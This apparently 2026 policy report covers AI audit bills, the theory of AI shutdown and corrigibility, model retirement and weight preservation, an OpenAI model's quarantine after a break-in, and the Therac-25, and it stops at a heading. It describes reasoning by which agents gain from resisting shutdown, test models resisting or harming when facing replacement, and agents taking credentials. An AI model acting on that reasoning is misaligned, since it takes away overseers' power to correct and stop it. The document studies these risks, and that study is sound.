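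The FRONTIER Act would require audits nationwide. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues in July, and that the House sent it to two committees. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes an annual independent compliance audit similar to Illinois's, but the Act would also set minimum requirements for the developer's framework, which would address part of the weakness in Illinois. A November redraft may have changed these July terms.

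Obernolte had circulated a different plan in June. Under that plan, described in his office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre would license auditors. The auditors would also assess whether a developer's framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which is harder than checking whether the developer followed it. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. An audit could also lead to a halt, but only if a federal or state attorney general asked a court for an injunction and a judge granted it.

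The other two schemes are promises. Associated Press and Forbes reported that on 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator may see a dangerous test while it is still running, which an annual auditor almost never will. But the company can narrow or end the commitment because it is voluntary.

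OpenAI supports much of this legislation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, endorsed both Californian bills and noted the company's earlier support for the Illinois one. He would prefer technical assessments to be a federal requirement, with consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that rich laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list, so the rules would burden its smaller rivals more. That objection is weaker in Illinois, where developers below $500 million are exempt. Whether OpenAI gives the next outside investigators the access it refused in July, such as access to training records, would be a better test of its support.

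### Should an auditor hold the switch?

Under any of these schemes, an auditor who finds something urgent can tell the developer, and sometimes the state, but must then wait for them to act. This looks like a gap, because the auditor may know more about the danger than any official and has less to lose from a pause than the developer's managers.

Aviation deliberately separates the power to investigate from the power to ground aircraft. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked OpenAI for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the American agency that investigates air accidents. It can demand evidence and controls the content of its reports, but it cannot ground an aircraft. It makes recommendations, and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decides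 whether to issue orders.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day. The NTSB took about 17 months to determine the cause, and it then criticised both Boeing and the FAA's oversight of Boeing. The FAA did not need to know the cause before acting, because a missing panel was reason enough to ground the other aircraft. The NTSB could criticise the FAA freely because it had no order of its own to defend. If it had grounded the aircraft itself, it would have had a reason to find later that the grounding was justified.

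The same division makes sense for annual auditors and incident investigators of AI. When a fault appears at a random moment, the next annual audit is six months away on average, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. METR and Redwood arrived after the shutdown. The power to halt a system would be of little use to either kind of auditor, but it would give developers a strong reason to show them less. It would also let a private firm that no voter or court had appointed cut off a service that hospitals depend on.

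But separating the roles only works if whoever receives an auditor's warning can act on it. The FAA can ground a fleet overnight, but the United States has no comparable regulator for AI, and the Commerce Department had to stretch export law to stop Fable 5. Until Congress creates such a regulator, an auditor's warning goes mainly to the company that caused the problem. Auditors should at least have to report an immediate danger directly to a public authority, without waiting for the developer to redact the report, and the authority should have to answer within days.

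Embedded evaluators differ from other auditors because they may be in the building when something goes wrong. It would be reasonable to let them pause an internal test or training run for a day, since no customer depends on it, if they explain the pause in writing to the company's board and the government. The company could then restart the run, but a named executive would have to sign the decision. Evaluators would rarely use this power if the company could dismiss them the next morning, so they would need a fixed term of appointment, or a regulator would need to choose them.

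## Why might a system accept or resist being switched off?

A manager, regulator or evaluator who orders a system to stop relies on it doing so. This is safe with most software, which cannot plan to avoid being switched off. An agent that plans its own actions might be able to, and computer scientists and philosophers have tried to work out when it would have a reason to try.

In research on AI shutdown, an agent "prefers" one outcome to another if its way of choosing actions ranks the first higher. The word doesn't imply that the agent has feelings or a will to live.

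### How a goal can count against shutdown

Suppose a hospital's booking agent has a single goal, to fill as many operating slots as it can. It fills 200 if it runs all night and 80 if the technician switches it off at midnight. By the agent's own measure, staying on is worth 120 slots, although nobody gave it the goal of staying on. The same holds for almost any goal that takes time to reach, so designers who want an agent to accept shutdown have to build that in.

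In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this argument draws a conclusion about the whole agent from one goal, when an agent may have several, including respect for what people want. If the booking agent gave enough weight to staff instructions, it would rank obeying the technician above 120 slots. The objection is fair, but somebody still has to make sure that the agent gives instructions that much weight. Tests have found some models interfering with shutdown, and in *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that none of the seven models they examined complied with stop requests in every scenario.

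### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a design under which a robot would do better by leaving its switch alone. Their robot has the goal of doing whatever is valuable to a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*, and it has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, which yields *U*, good or bad.
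- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting while the human either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose the human knows *U* and allows only good actions. Deferring then yields *U* when *U* is positive and 0 otherwise, which averages to E[max(*U*, 0)], where E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. Acting at once yields E[*U*], and switching itself off yields 0. Since max(*U*, 0) is never lower than *U* or 0, deferring is never worse than either alternative. It is strictly better whenever the robot sees some chance of both a good result and a bad one.

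For example, let *U* be +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the bad action. The robot gains 6 by deferring rather than switching itself off.

A robot gains from letting a human switch it off because the human knows something about whether its action is good. When a well-informed human presses the switch, the robot learns that the action was bad. A power cut caused by lightning would give the robot no information about the action, so the robot would have a reason to protect itself from one.

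### Confident systems and fallible overseers

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, sometimes blocking a good action and sometimes allowing a bad one, then deferring in the example is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e*, or 6 − 14*e*. The robot does better by deferring than by switching itself off as long as *e* is below about 43%, so it is uncertain enough to defer even to a human who is wrong 40% of the time.

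A robot that is confident its action is good would not accept being switched off. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20, and only the robot's confidence changes.

| Robot's confidence that *U* is +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Defers if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |

A robot that is 99% sure it is right expects to do better by bypassing the switch if the human makes more than one mistake in 50. Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But the calculation uses the robot's confidence whether or not it is justified, so a robot that is wrongly 99% sure is more likely to bypass the switch than a less confident one, even though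 the switch is meant for such errors.

The robot's choice also depends on which kind of mistake the overseer makes. If the robot is 95% sure its action is good, deferring to an overseer who allows every good action but misses half of the bad ones is worth 9.0, which is still better than acting. Deferring to an overseer who catches every bad action but blocks one good action in eight is worth only 8.3, so the robot bypasses the switch. False alarms are therefore the main reason this robot would stop cooperating, and a cautious policy like OpenAI's 30-minute rule is bound to produce them. Short pauses reduce the problem because a good action delayed by an hour loses little of its value, but the game only allows final stops.

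A fixed error rate is a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, the human errs mostly when little is at stake, which makes deferring more attractive. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot may have, and finds that the robot's choice whether to defer depends on just five statistics.

A designer might respond by keeping the robot permanently unsure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too little confidence often fails to pick the useful action. The loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from, as a capable agent does. They also acknowledge that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot that could learn about *U* another way might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

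### When the system is wrong about what people value

The case for deferring assumes that the robot's list of possible human goals includes the real one and that its prior, the set of probabilities it starts with, is sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen otherwise. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the off-switch game.)

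In Carey's example, a programming slip reverses a sign in one system out of ten. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The faulty system calculates the risky action as worth either 2 or 54, and the human's instructions can only help it judge which of those values is correct. Both are higher than 1, so it chooses the risky action whatever the human recommends and continues even when the human tells it to shut down.

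The disaster happens in 5% of games (10% × 50%), with a loss of 50 each time, so the average loss is 2.5 per game. The human can never gain more than 2, so the average outcome is negative whatever the human does.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical case in which programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by saying when they are unhappy. The agent might be quite unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and eager to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

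Carey's objection is serious because people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake. Carey suggests a small separate module that forces a shutdown on command and is simple enough for engineers to verify, so that it works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. In the example, such a module lets the human gain 0.9 on average by asking for the safe action and then shutting the system down if it disobeys. The hospital technician's power to revoke the booking agent's passwords works in much the same way, because it does not depend on the model's calculations. But Carey also shows that the losses return if the faulty system can reach its goal by a route on which the module has no effect, so the module is reliable only if the system has no reason to look for such a route.

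### Corrigibility, and the systems an agent creates

Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists correction by the people responsible for it. Such an agent lets them change it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It also preserves their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

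To make the problem precise, they reduced it to a single shutdown button and set five conditions for the agent's utility function, the formula by which it scores outcomes:

1. The agent must have an incentive to shut down when somebody presses the button.
2. It must have no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. It must have no incentive to press the button itself or cause somebody else to.
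4. It must have an incentive to create other agents, including successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it must do its ordinary job.

An agent that wants to be shut down but cannot reach its off switch might do damage on purpose so that people switch it off.

The fourth condition matters most when somebody has to replace a system. Suppose the booking agent has set up a second agent to send text messages. If the technician stops the booking agent and it obeys perfectly, patients may still receive texts from an agent that the technician has never heard of. An agent's good behaviour at its own off switch is therefore only part of what people need from it. (This concerns systems that an agent builds or starts by itself. A developer can also pass faults from one model to the next through training.)

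Soares and colleagues doubt that penalising an agent for building anything without an off switch would work, because the agent would still gain from getting round the rule. It would have a reason to search for something that has the same effect as an agent without a switch but falls outside the penalty's definition. They would rather remove the agent's incentive than try to block every way of acting on it.

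### Why utility indifference does not pass the switch on

One way to remove the incentive is utility indifference, a technique developed by Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*. The agent has a task score, which applies if nobody presses the button, and a shutdown score, which applies if somebody does. If shutting down scores too low, the agent gains by protecting itself from the button, and if it scores too high, the agent gains by getting the button pressed. Utility indifference adds a correction to the shutdown score that makes the two cases exactly equal:

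correction = expected task score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody presses

Suppose the agent expects a task score of 100 and a shutdown score of 5. A correction of 95 is added to the shutdown score, so the agent expects 100 whether or not anyone presses the button. It would not give up any of its score to make a press more or less likely. If someone does press the button, the agent still shuts down properly, because the correction is the same whatever it does afterwards.

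But the correction also removes any reason for the agent to build an off switch into the systems it creates. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and has to write the software for the heavy machinery. Adding a stop command takes slightly more work, so the agent has a reason to leave it out.

| Software the agent writes | Task score if nobody presses | Shutdown score if somebody presses | Correction | Corrected score if somebody presses |
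|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the stop command | 99 | 5 | 94 | 99 |
| Machines ignore it | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The unstoppable machines get a catastrophically low shutdown score, but the correction fully compensates the agent for that. The agent is left comparing 99 with the stop command to 100 without it, so it leaves the command out. Soares and colleagues prove that the same happens however small the gain and however great the danger.

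Their version also makes the agent act as though nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, an average of 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent calculates its expected score as 10 and builds the arm. It has arranged its own shutdown, which the third condition rules out.

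Armstrong's own version of the technique does pass on the switch, but it makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. Soares and colleagues suspect a deeper conflict between doing the ordinary job as well as possible and spending effort on keeping every new system stoppable, but they could not say how much effort is right. An agent told to preserve its off switch above all else might do little except check that the switch still works.

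### Learners that take no account of interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and reward can come to avoid interruptions without planning to. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a worker shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Work outside then earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. By trying to keep the robot dry, the worker has unintentionally taught it to neglect its more important job. In another setting, a robot might learn to disable its off switch.

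Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot to learn as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on how its learning algorithm estimates the reward each action leads to. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both update this estimate after every step using the value of the next action. Q-learning uses the best next action available, even if the robot did something else. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took, including any action a human forced on it. Interruptions therefore distort Sarsa's estimates but leave Q-learning's intact in the long run. Sarsa can be fixed with a small change, so that it uses the action the robot would have chosen if nobody had interfered.

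The result is encouraging because it is proved for algorithms that people use and requires no special goal or correction term. But it assumes that the designers gave the robot the right reward, which Carey questioned. It also holds only in the long run, and the proof requires the button to sometimes have no effect early in training, so that the robot explores enough. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether policy-search algorithms, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly, could easily have the same property. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models by reward.

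An agent that does not take interruptions into account will not prepare for them. That is a drawback if a hospital plans to retire its booking agent on Friday and wants it to leave its work in good order. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Thornley's theorem and proposal

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *The shutdown problem* (2024) that the difficulty is general. The paper considers agents that meet several modest-looking conditions, such as having consistent preferences, looking ahead when they choose, and caring about tampering with the shutdown button only for its results. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. According to the abstract of an earlier version,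 *The Shutdown Problem*, patience makes this worse, because an agent that gives more weight to the distant future will sacrifice more to control the button.

Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the human's request. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but it drops the thing when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to continue until somebody asks it to stop. The request is evidence of danger, which lowers the value of continuing, and an agent that respects people's wishes would also prefer not to defy it. This is a good reason not to expect resistance from every capable agent, but it is less reassuring about a faulty one, because Carey's system with the reversed sign does not treat the request as evidence of danger.

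Thornley's own solution is to remove the preferences that the theorem depends on. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, a condition called POST. Such an agent prefers filling 80 slots by midnight to filling 60 by midnight, but has no preference between filling 80 by midnight and filling 200 by morning. Utility indifference depends on an exact balance, which any small bonus on one side would upset. Under POST, a bonus changes nothing, because the agent does not rank courses of different lengths at all. It tries to do well in whatever time it has and gives up nothing to get more time.

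In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents in this way, using a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing courses of the same length. The agents learn to vary the length at random while doing as well as possible within each. In the test games, which Thorstad describes, an agent collects coins on a grid and can make the game longer by stepping on a certain square. The trained agents came close to the best possible results, both in collecting coins for a given length and in not favouring any length. This shows that the training can work in simple games, but it is much weaker evidence about how an agent with a hospital's passwords would behave.

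Thorstad objects that the proposal wastes ability. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent lengthens the game and collects 100. A POST agent chooses between the two at random and averages about 50, yet it gets full marks on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, which compares each result only with the best possible for that game length. The loss would matter to a hospital that expected its booking agent to move itself to a backup server before maintenance. In most jobs, though, people decide how long an agent runs, and they can move it themselves. If the training works, giving up some initiative in that one respect seems reasonable.

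*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining such gaps in an agent's preferences with the uncertainty of the off-switch game. This is sensible because uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer to humans, and a lack of preference may still help after it has stopped deferring.

Thornley's proposal less clearly meets Soares and colleagues' condition on successors. A POST agent could still build another agent that prefers to stay on. The reply is that the POST agent would give up nothing to hide what it had built, so people should notice the new agent more easily. That is weaker than giving the POST agent a reason to ensure that its successors can be switched off. Whoever runs such an agent would still need a list of every program and agent it has started, and a way to stop each of them.

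## What happens to a model when it is retired?

Developers retire most AI models on a date announced weeks or months earlier, rather than in an emergency. The usual reason is cost. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number, so old models take up capacity that the company wants for new ones. Customers can no longer use a retired model, but the developer usually still has its weights and must decide what to do with them.

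### From the notice to the last request

In a planned retirement, the developer announces a date, names a replacement, stops serving the model on that date, and then stores or deletes the weights. Between the announcement and that date, the developer calls the model "deprecated". It still works, but the developer advises customers to switch to another model.

Suppose the hospital's booking agent depends on a model that is about to be retired. The hospital has to test the replacement, adjust the agent's program and switch over before the deadline. Otherwise, the agent's requests will return errors. The warning may not reach the right person. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company emails customers who use a model through its own API (the interface customers' software uses to call the model), but tells those who use a cloud platform to check the dates themselves.

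The main developers promise different amounts of notice. The table draws on Anthropic's page, the equivalent page from OpenAI, and Google's *Gemini deprecations*.

| Developer | Minimum notice | What customers know before the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | A tentative earliest date for each model |
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants and image models, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Nothing |
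| Google | "Advance notice", with no fixed minimum | An earliest possible date for many models |

Anthropic now gives little more than its minimum notice before retiring a model. All five of its notices between January and November 2026 allowed 60 to 62 days, whereas it gave Claude Opus 3 more than six months in 2025. Recent models also have an earliest retirement date, one year after release, which helps users plan. A hospital that adopts a model on the day it is released can plan on having it for a year, but one that adopts it ten months later may have only two months.

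OpenAI promises the longest notice, six months, with an exception for safety and legal compliance. It does not always seem to keep this promise. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for its remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which appear to be neither previews nor specialised variants. OpenAI gives no reason on its page.

When OpenAI retires a model, customers also lose any version of it they have trained on OpenAI's service. GPT-4o shuts down on 14 January 2027, eight days after OpenAI stops accepting new training jobs on its self-service platform. By then, a hospital with a customised GPT-4o can move to the recommended replacement but can no longer customise it there in the same way.

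Google's shutdown dates can change. In June its page listed 16 October 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for the main Gemini 2.5 models. In September Google announced that those models were not deprecated and would run until further notice, but only for customers who had used them before. The replacements Google recommends can also be short-lived. It recommended two replacements for some image models due to shut down on 24 June, and one of them was a preview model due to shut down on 25 June.

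### Who has a say in the date

The developer sets a model's retirement date on its own service, and often ties it to its next product. According to Google Cloud's *Model versions*, for example, Google announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access one month before that date.

Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's cloud services set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they offer, so a customer can sometimes keep using a model for longer by switching supplier. OpenAI may sell a developer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. A large hospital group could perhaps afford this, but a small clinic probably couldn't.

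The EU AI Act and the American bills of 2026 deal with stopping unsafe models but give customers no obvious right to keep using a safe one. A hospital that needs more than 60 days to approve new software therefore has to negotiate a longer notice period in its contract before relying on the model.

### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to write a report on each model it retires and to interview the model about its development and use. Staff record any preferences the model expresses about future models, but Anthropic did not promise to act on them.

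Anthropic gave four reasons for these measures. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable. Researchers still have much to learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones. The third reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios where Claude Opus 4 faced replacement, it mostly argued for its survival by ethical means, but it sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left it no ethical option. The fourth and most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

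Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the model officially retired on 5 January 2026, but paying users of Anthropic's website can still use it and developers can apply for access. In its interview, the model gave answers expressing interest in sharing its reflections outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog and planned to post the model's essays weekly for at least three months, with staff reviewing but not editing them. Anthropic chose Opus 3 for this treatment partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, and has not promised the same for other models.

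In an earlier trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave generally neutral answers about its own retirement, but asked for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

The interviews are weak evidence of what a model prefers, if it prefers anything. Anthropic acknowledges that the context can bias the answers. More seriously, Anthropic wants to train its models to respond more positively to being replaced. Opus 3 described itself as "at peace with my own retirement", but a model trained to give that answer would give it whatever its preferences. A sceptic could add that interviews and blogs encourage people to treat a product as a person, which may suit the company that sells it.

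It is also unclear whether Anthropic's promise to keep a model's weights makes the model safer to retire. A booking agent whose goal is to fill operating slots cannot fill any while its weights are in storage, so the promise gives it no reason to accept a shutdown. Claude Opus 4 objected most when its replacement did not share its values, and storing the old weights does not change the replacement's values. The promise might still help with a model whose behaviour depends on whether replacement is final. Anthropic could test this by running the same scenarios with and without telling the model about the promise.

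The commitment also has practical limits. Anthropic can change it, and the announcement does not cover who would receive the weights if the company failed or was bought. Outside researchers still cannot repeat experiments on a retired model that only Anthropic can run, though they can request access to Opus 3. Still, storing the weights costs very little compared with serving a model and lets the company restore the model later, so the promise seems worthwhile even if the arguments about safety and welfare turn out to be wrong.

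### How users delayed the retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026) reports that Sam Altman also promised users ample notice before any future retirement.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would permanently remove GPT-4o on 13 February. That gave users 15 days' notice, much less than OpenAI now promises developers for any model except a preview. OpenAI said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It said it had since used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

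The 0.1% figure may understate how popular the model was. OpenAI did not say which users it had counted, and free users could not choose GPT-4o. If the figure covers all users and 5% of them pay, then 2% of those who could choose the model did so. That is still a small minority, but on a service with hundreds of millions of users it is hundreds of thousands of people.

After ordinary subscribers lost access to GPT-4o, business and education customers could still use it inside their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers can call some versions of the model through the API until January 2027, 11 months after ordinary subscribers lost access.

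The protests won paying users about six more months and some influence over the replacement. They worked because many customers complained at once and OpenAI could easily restore the old model. But subscribers had no contract guaranteeing them GPT-4o and no copy of the weights. Once most customers had moved to newer models, those who remained had little to bargain with.

Some people disagreed with OpenAI's decision to give in. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* relays the view that users' attachment to GPT-4o was a safety problem because it made the model harder to retire. OpenAI had already had to reverse an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model flattered users excessively. Training that makes a model pleasant to talk to may also make it difficult to switch off, even if the model does not plan against its own shutdown. But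 users who complain are sometimes right that the replacement is worse for their purpose, and a developer that dismissed every complaint as attachment would miss this.

### The quarantine of OpenAI's internal model

Developers can also retire a dangerous model to contain it. The internal research model behind most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had no customers to warn and no published retirement date. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and ended researchers' access to it.

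Quarantining a model requires securing its saved versions as well as switching off the running copies. Training produces many of these versions, called checkpoints, and each can run on its own. OpenAI reports that it moved the checkpoints of this family of models into restricted storage, removed the copies from the places where researchers had been using them, and began to change their encryption keys. Changing the keys was a sensible precaution because agents had obtained credentials inside OpenAI's systems during the incident.

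The checkpoint that OpenAI had overlooked was not found until a day after the company announced the quarantine. A developer could avoid this by keeping an up-to-date register of every saved version, including where it is stored and who can run it.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, suggested that the quarantine could mean OpenAI had slowed or stopped research in this area. The quarantine alone is weak evidence for that. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and presumably still wants models with those abilities. Quarantining the weights does not remove the data and methods used to train the model.

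### Should a developer keep the weights or delete them?

A developer can do four things with the weights of a model it retires.

| Choice | Who can still run the model | Can the developer bring it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited service, as with Claude Opus 3 | Some customers | Yes |
| Ordinary storage | The developer's staff | Yes |
| Quarantine, as with OpenAI's internal model | Nobody in ordinary work | Yes, with the keys |
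| Deletion | Nobody, unless a copy survives | Only by training it again |

The best reason to keep the weights of a model that has done harm is that they are evidence. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether an agent would have gone further under different circumstances. They can test that only by running the model, and OpenAI's quarantine prevented them from doing so. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, and researchers can look for common causes more easily if the models still exist. A developer that fears a lawsuit might prefer to delete the weights, so it should not be free to decide alone. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve the weights after a government shutdown order.

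For ordinary models, the main benefits of keeping a retired model are repeatable research and rollback. If a model no longer exists, a scientist who reported in 2025 that it gave biased medical advice cannot check the result or measure whether a successor has improved. A hospital that finds a serious fault in the replacement may want the old model back within hours. To restore it that quickly, the developer needs the weights, the software that runs the model and enough free chips. The software and chips become harder to guarantee as the years pass.

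The argument for deleting a retired model is that a stored copy could be stolen or later misused. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. If thieves had a 1% chance of stealing it each year, the chance over 20 years would be about 18%. A developer in financial trouble, or its new owner, might also unlock a quarantined model because its abilities are valuable.

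The risk of theft varies greatly between models. Thieves who reached the storage of an ordinary retired model would probably find newer and more capable models nearby, so deleting the old one would protect very little. The internal model was more dangerous, but its theft may matter less over time, since OpenAI expected many outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. The danger from stolen weights is therefore probably greatest in the first year or two, when investigators also need the model most.

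Deletion may also give false reassurance. A developer that overlooks a checkpoint when putting a model into secure storage could also overlook it when deleting the model, and deleting the original does not remove models that somebody has already trained from it.

For most models, keeping the weights is better, since a developer can delete them later but cannot undo a deletion. A dangerous model's weights need much stronger protection than ordinary storage provides. The developer could encrypt them and split the key with an outside body, so that neither could unlock them alone, and allow experiments only on isolated computers. Once investigators finish, the developer and the outside body could decide together whether keeping the model is still worth the risk. If the developer cannot protect the weights that well, deleting them is safer, provided investigators have had a chance to examine the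 model first.

### When a regulator orders deletion

A company may also have to delete a model because it had no right to the data it used for training. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has required this in several settlements.

One of them involved Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. Everalbum told users it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on. The FTC alleged that the feature was on by default for most users, and that for a time they could not turn it off. It also alleged that the company used faces from their photos to develop face recognition software for business customers, and that it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts after promising to delete them.

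A settlement the FTC announced in January 2021 required Everalbum to delete those photos and any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. It paid no fine. If the FTC had ordered it to delete only the photos, Everalbum could have kept the software it had built from them and continued selling it. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, pointed out that the agency had let earlier violators keep such algorithms.

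An order like this punishes a company for how it made a model, even if the model is not dangerous. It is a blunt remedy for a general-purpose model trained on data from a vast number of sources. If a developer had obtained one source in 1,000 unlawfully, the order could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and cut off every hospital that relied on it. The FTC could instead give the developer a deadline to train a replacement without the unlawful data and move its customers, but the developer would keep earning money from that data until then. To remove the incentive to delay, the settlement could require the developer to hand over any profits the old model makes during the transition.

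## Why has replacement software repeated old faults?

An organisation that retires a system often reuses parts of it in the successor. Parts that have run for years without trouble seem safer than new ones, and reusing them saves work. But they can also carry over faults that nobody noticed in the old system. Three accidents that predate current AI are useful examples because investigators could read the code behind them line by line, which nobody can do with a trained model.

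### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with beams of electrons or X-rays. AECL, a company owned by the Canadian government, installed eleven machines in American and Canadian hospitals. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The earlier Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, which keep the beam off unless the equipment is set correctly. AECL reused some of the Therac-20's software in the new machine but left out some of the interlocks and relied on the software instead. In its safety analysis of March 1983, AECL assumed that testing had dealt with programming errors and excluded any that remained.

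X-ray treatment needs an electron beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment does, because the equipment that turns the beam into X-rays and spreads them evenly absorbs most of it. The danger is a beam at X-ray strength without that equipment in its path. This is what happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, and the software began setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
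2. She changed the "x" to "e" for electrons before the eight seconds were up.
3. One part of the program moved the equipment into position for electrons. Another part, which controlled the beam, missed the change and kept the X-ray settings.
4. The operator turned on the beam. It overwhelmed the radiation detectors, so the display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, apparently far too little.
5. She pressed "P" to proceed, and the machine fired again.

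The patient was prescribed 180 rads but, according to later simulations, received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times as much. The patient died five months later.

The operator had little reason to suspect an overdose. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain, and she had been taught that an overdose was virtually impossible. She could not see or hear the patient because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The machines stopped so often for harmless reasons that operators had learned to carry on. One clinic had an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

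The Therac-20 had the same fault. Fuses on a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago sometimes blew three times a week when new students started using it, then stopped blowing for months. Leveson and Turner recount that after the Texas accidents, a physicist at the university worked out that the students' unusual ways of correcting their entries were triggering the fault. The hardware had kept the beam off each time, so the fault had only been a nuisance.

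### Who could have stopped the Therac-25

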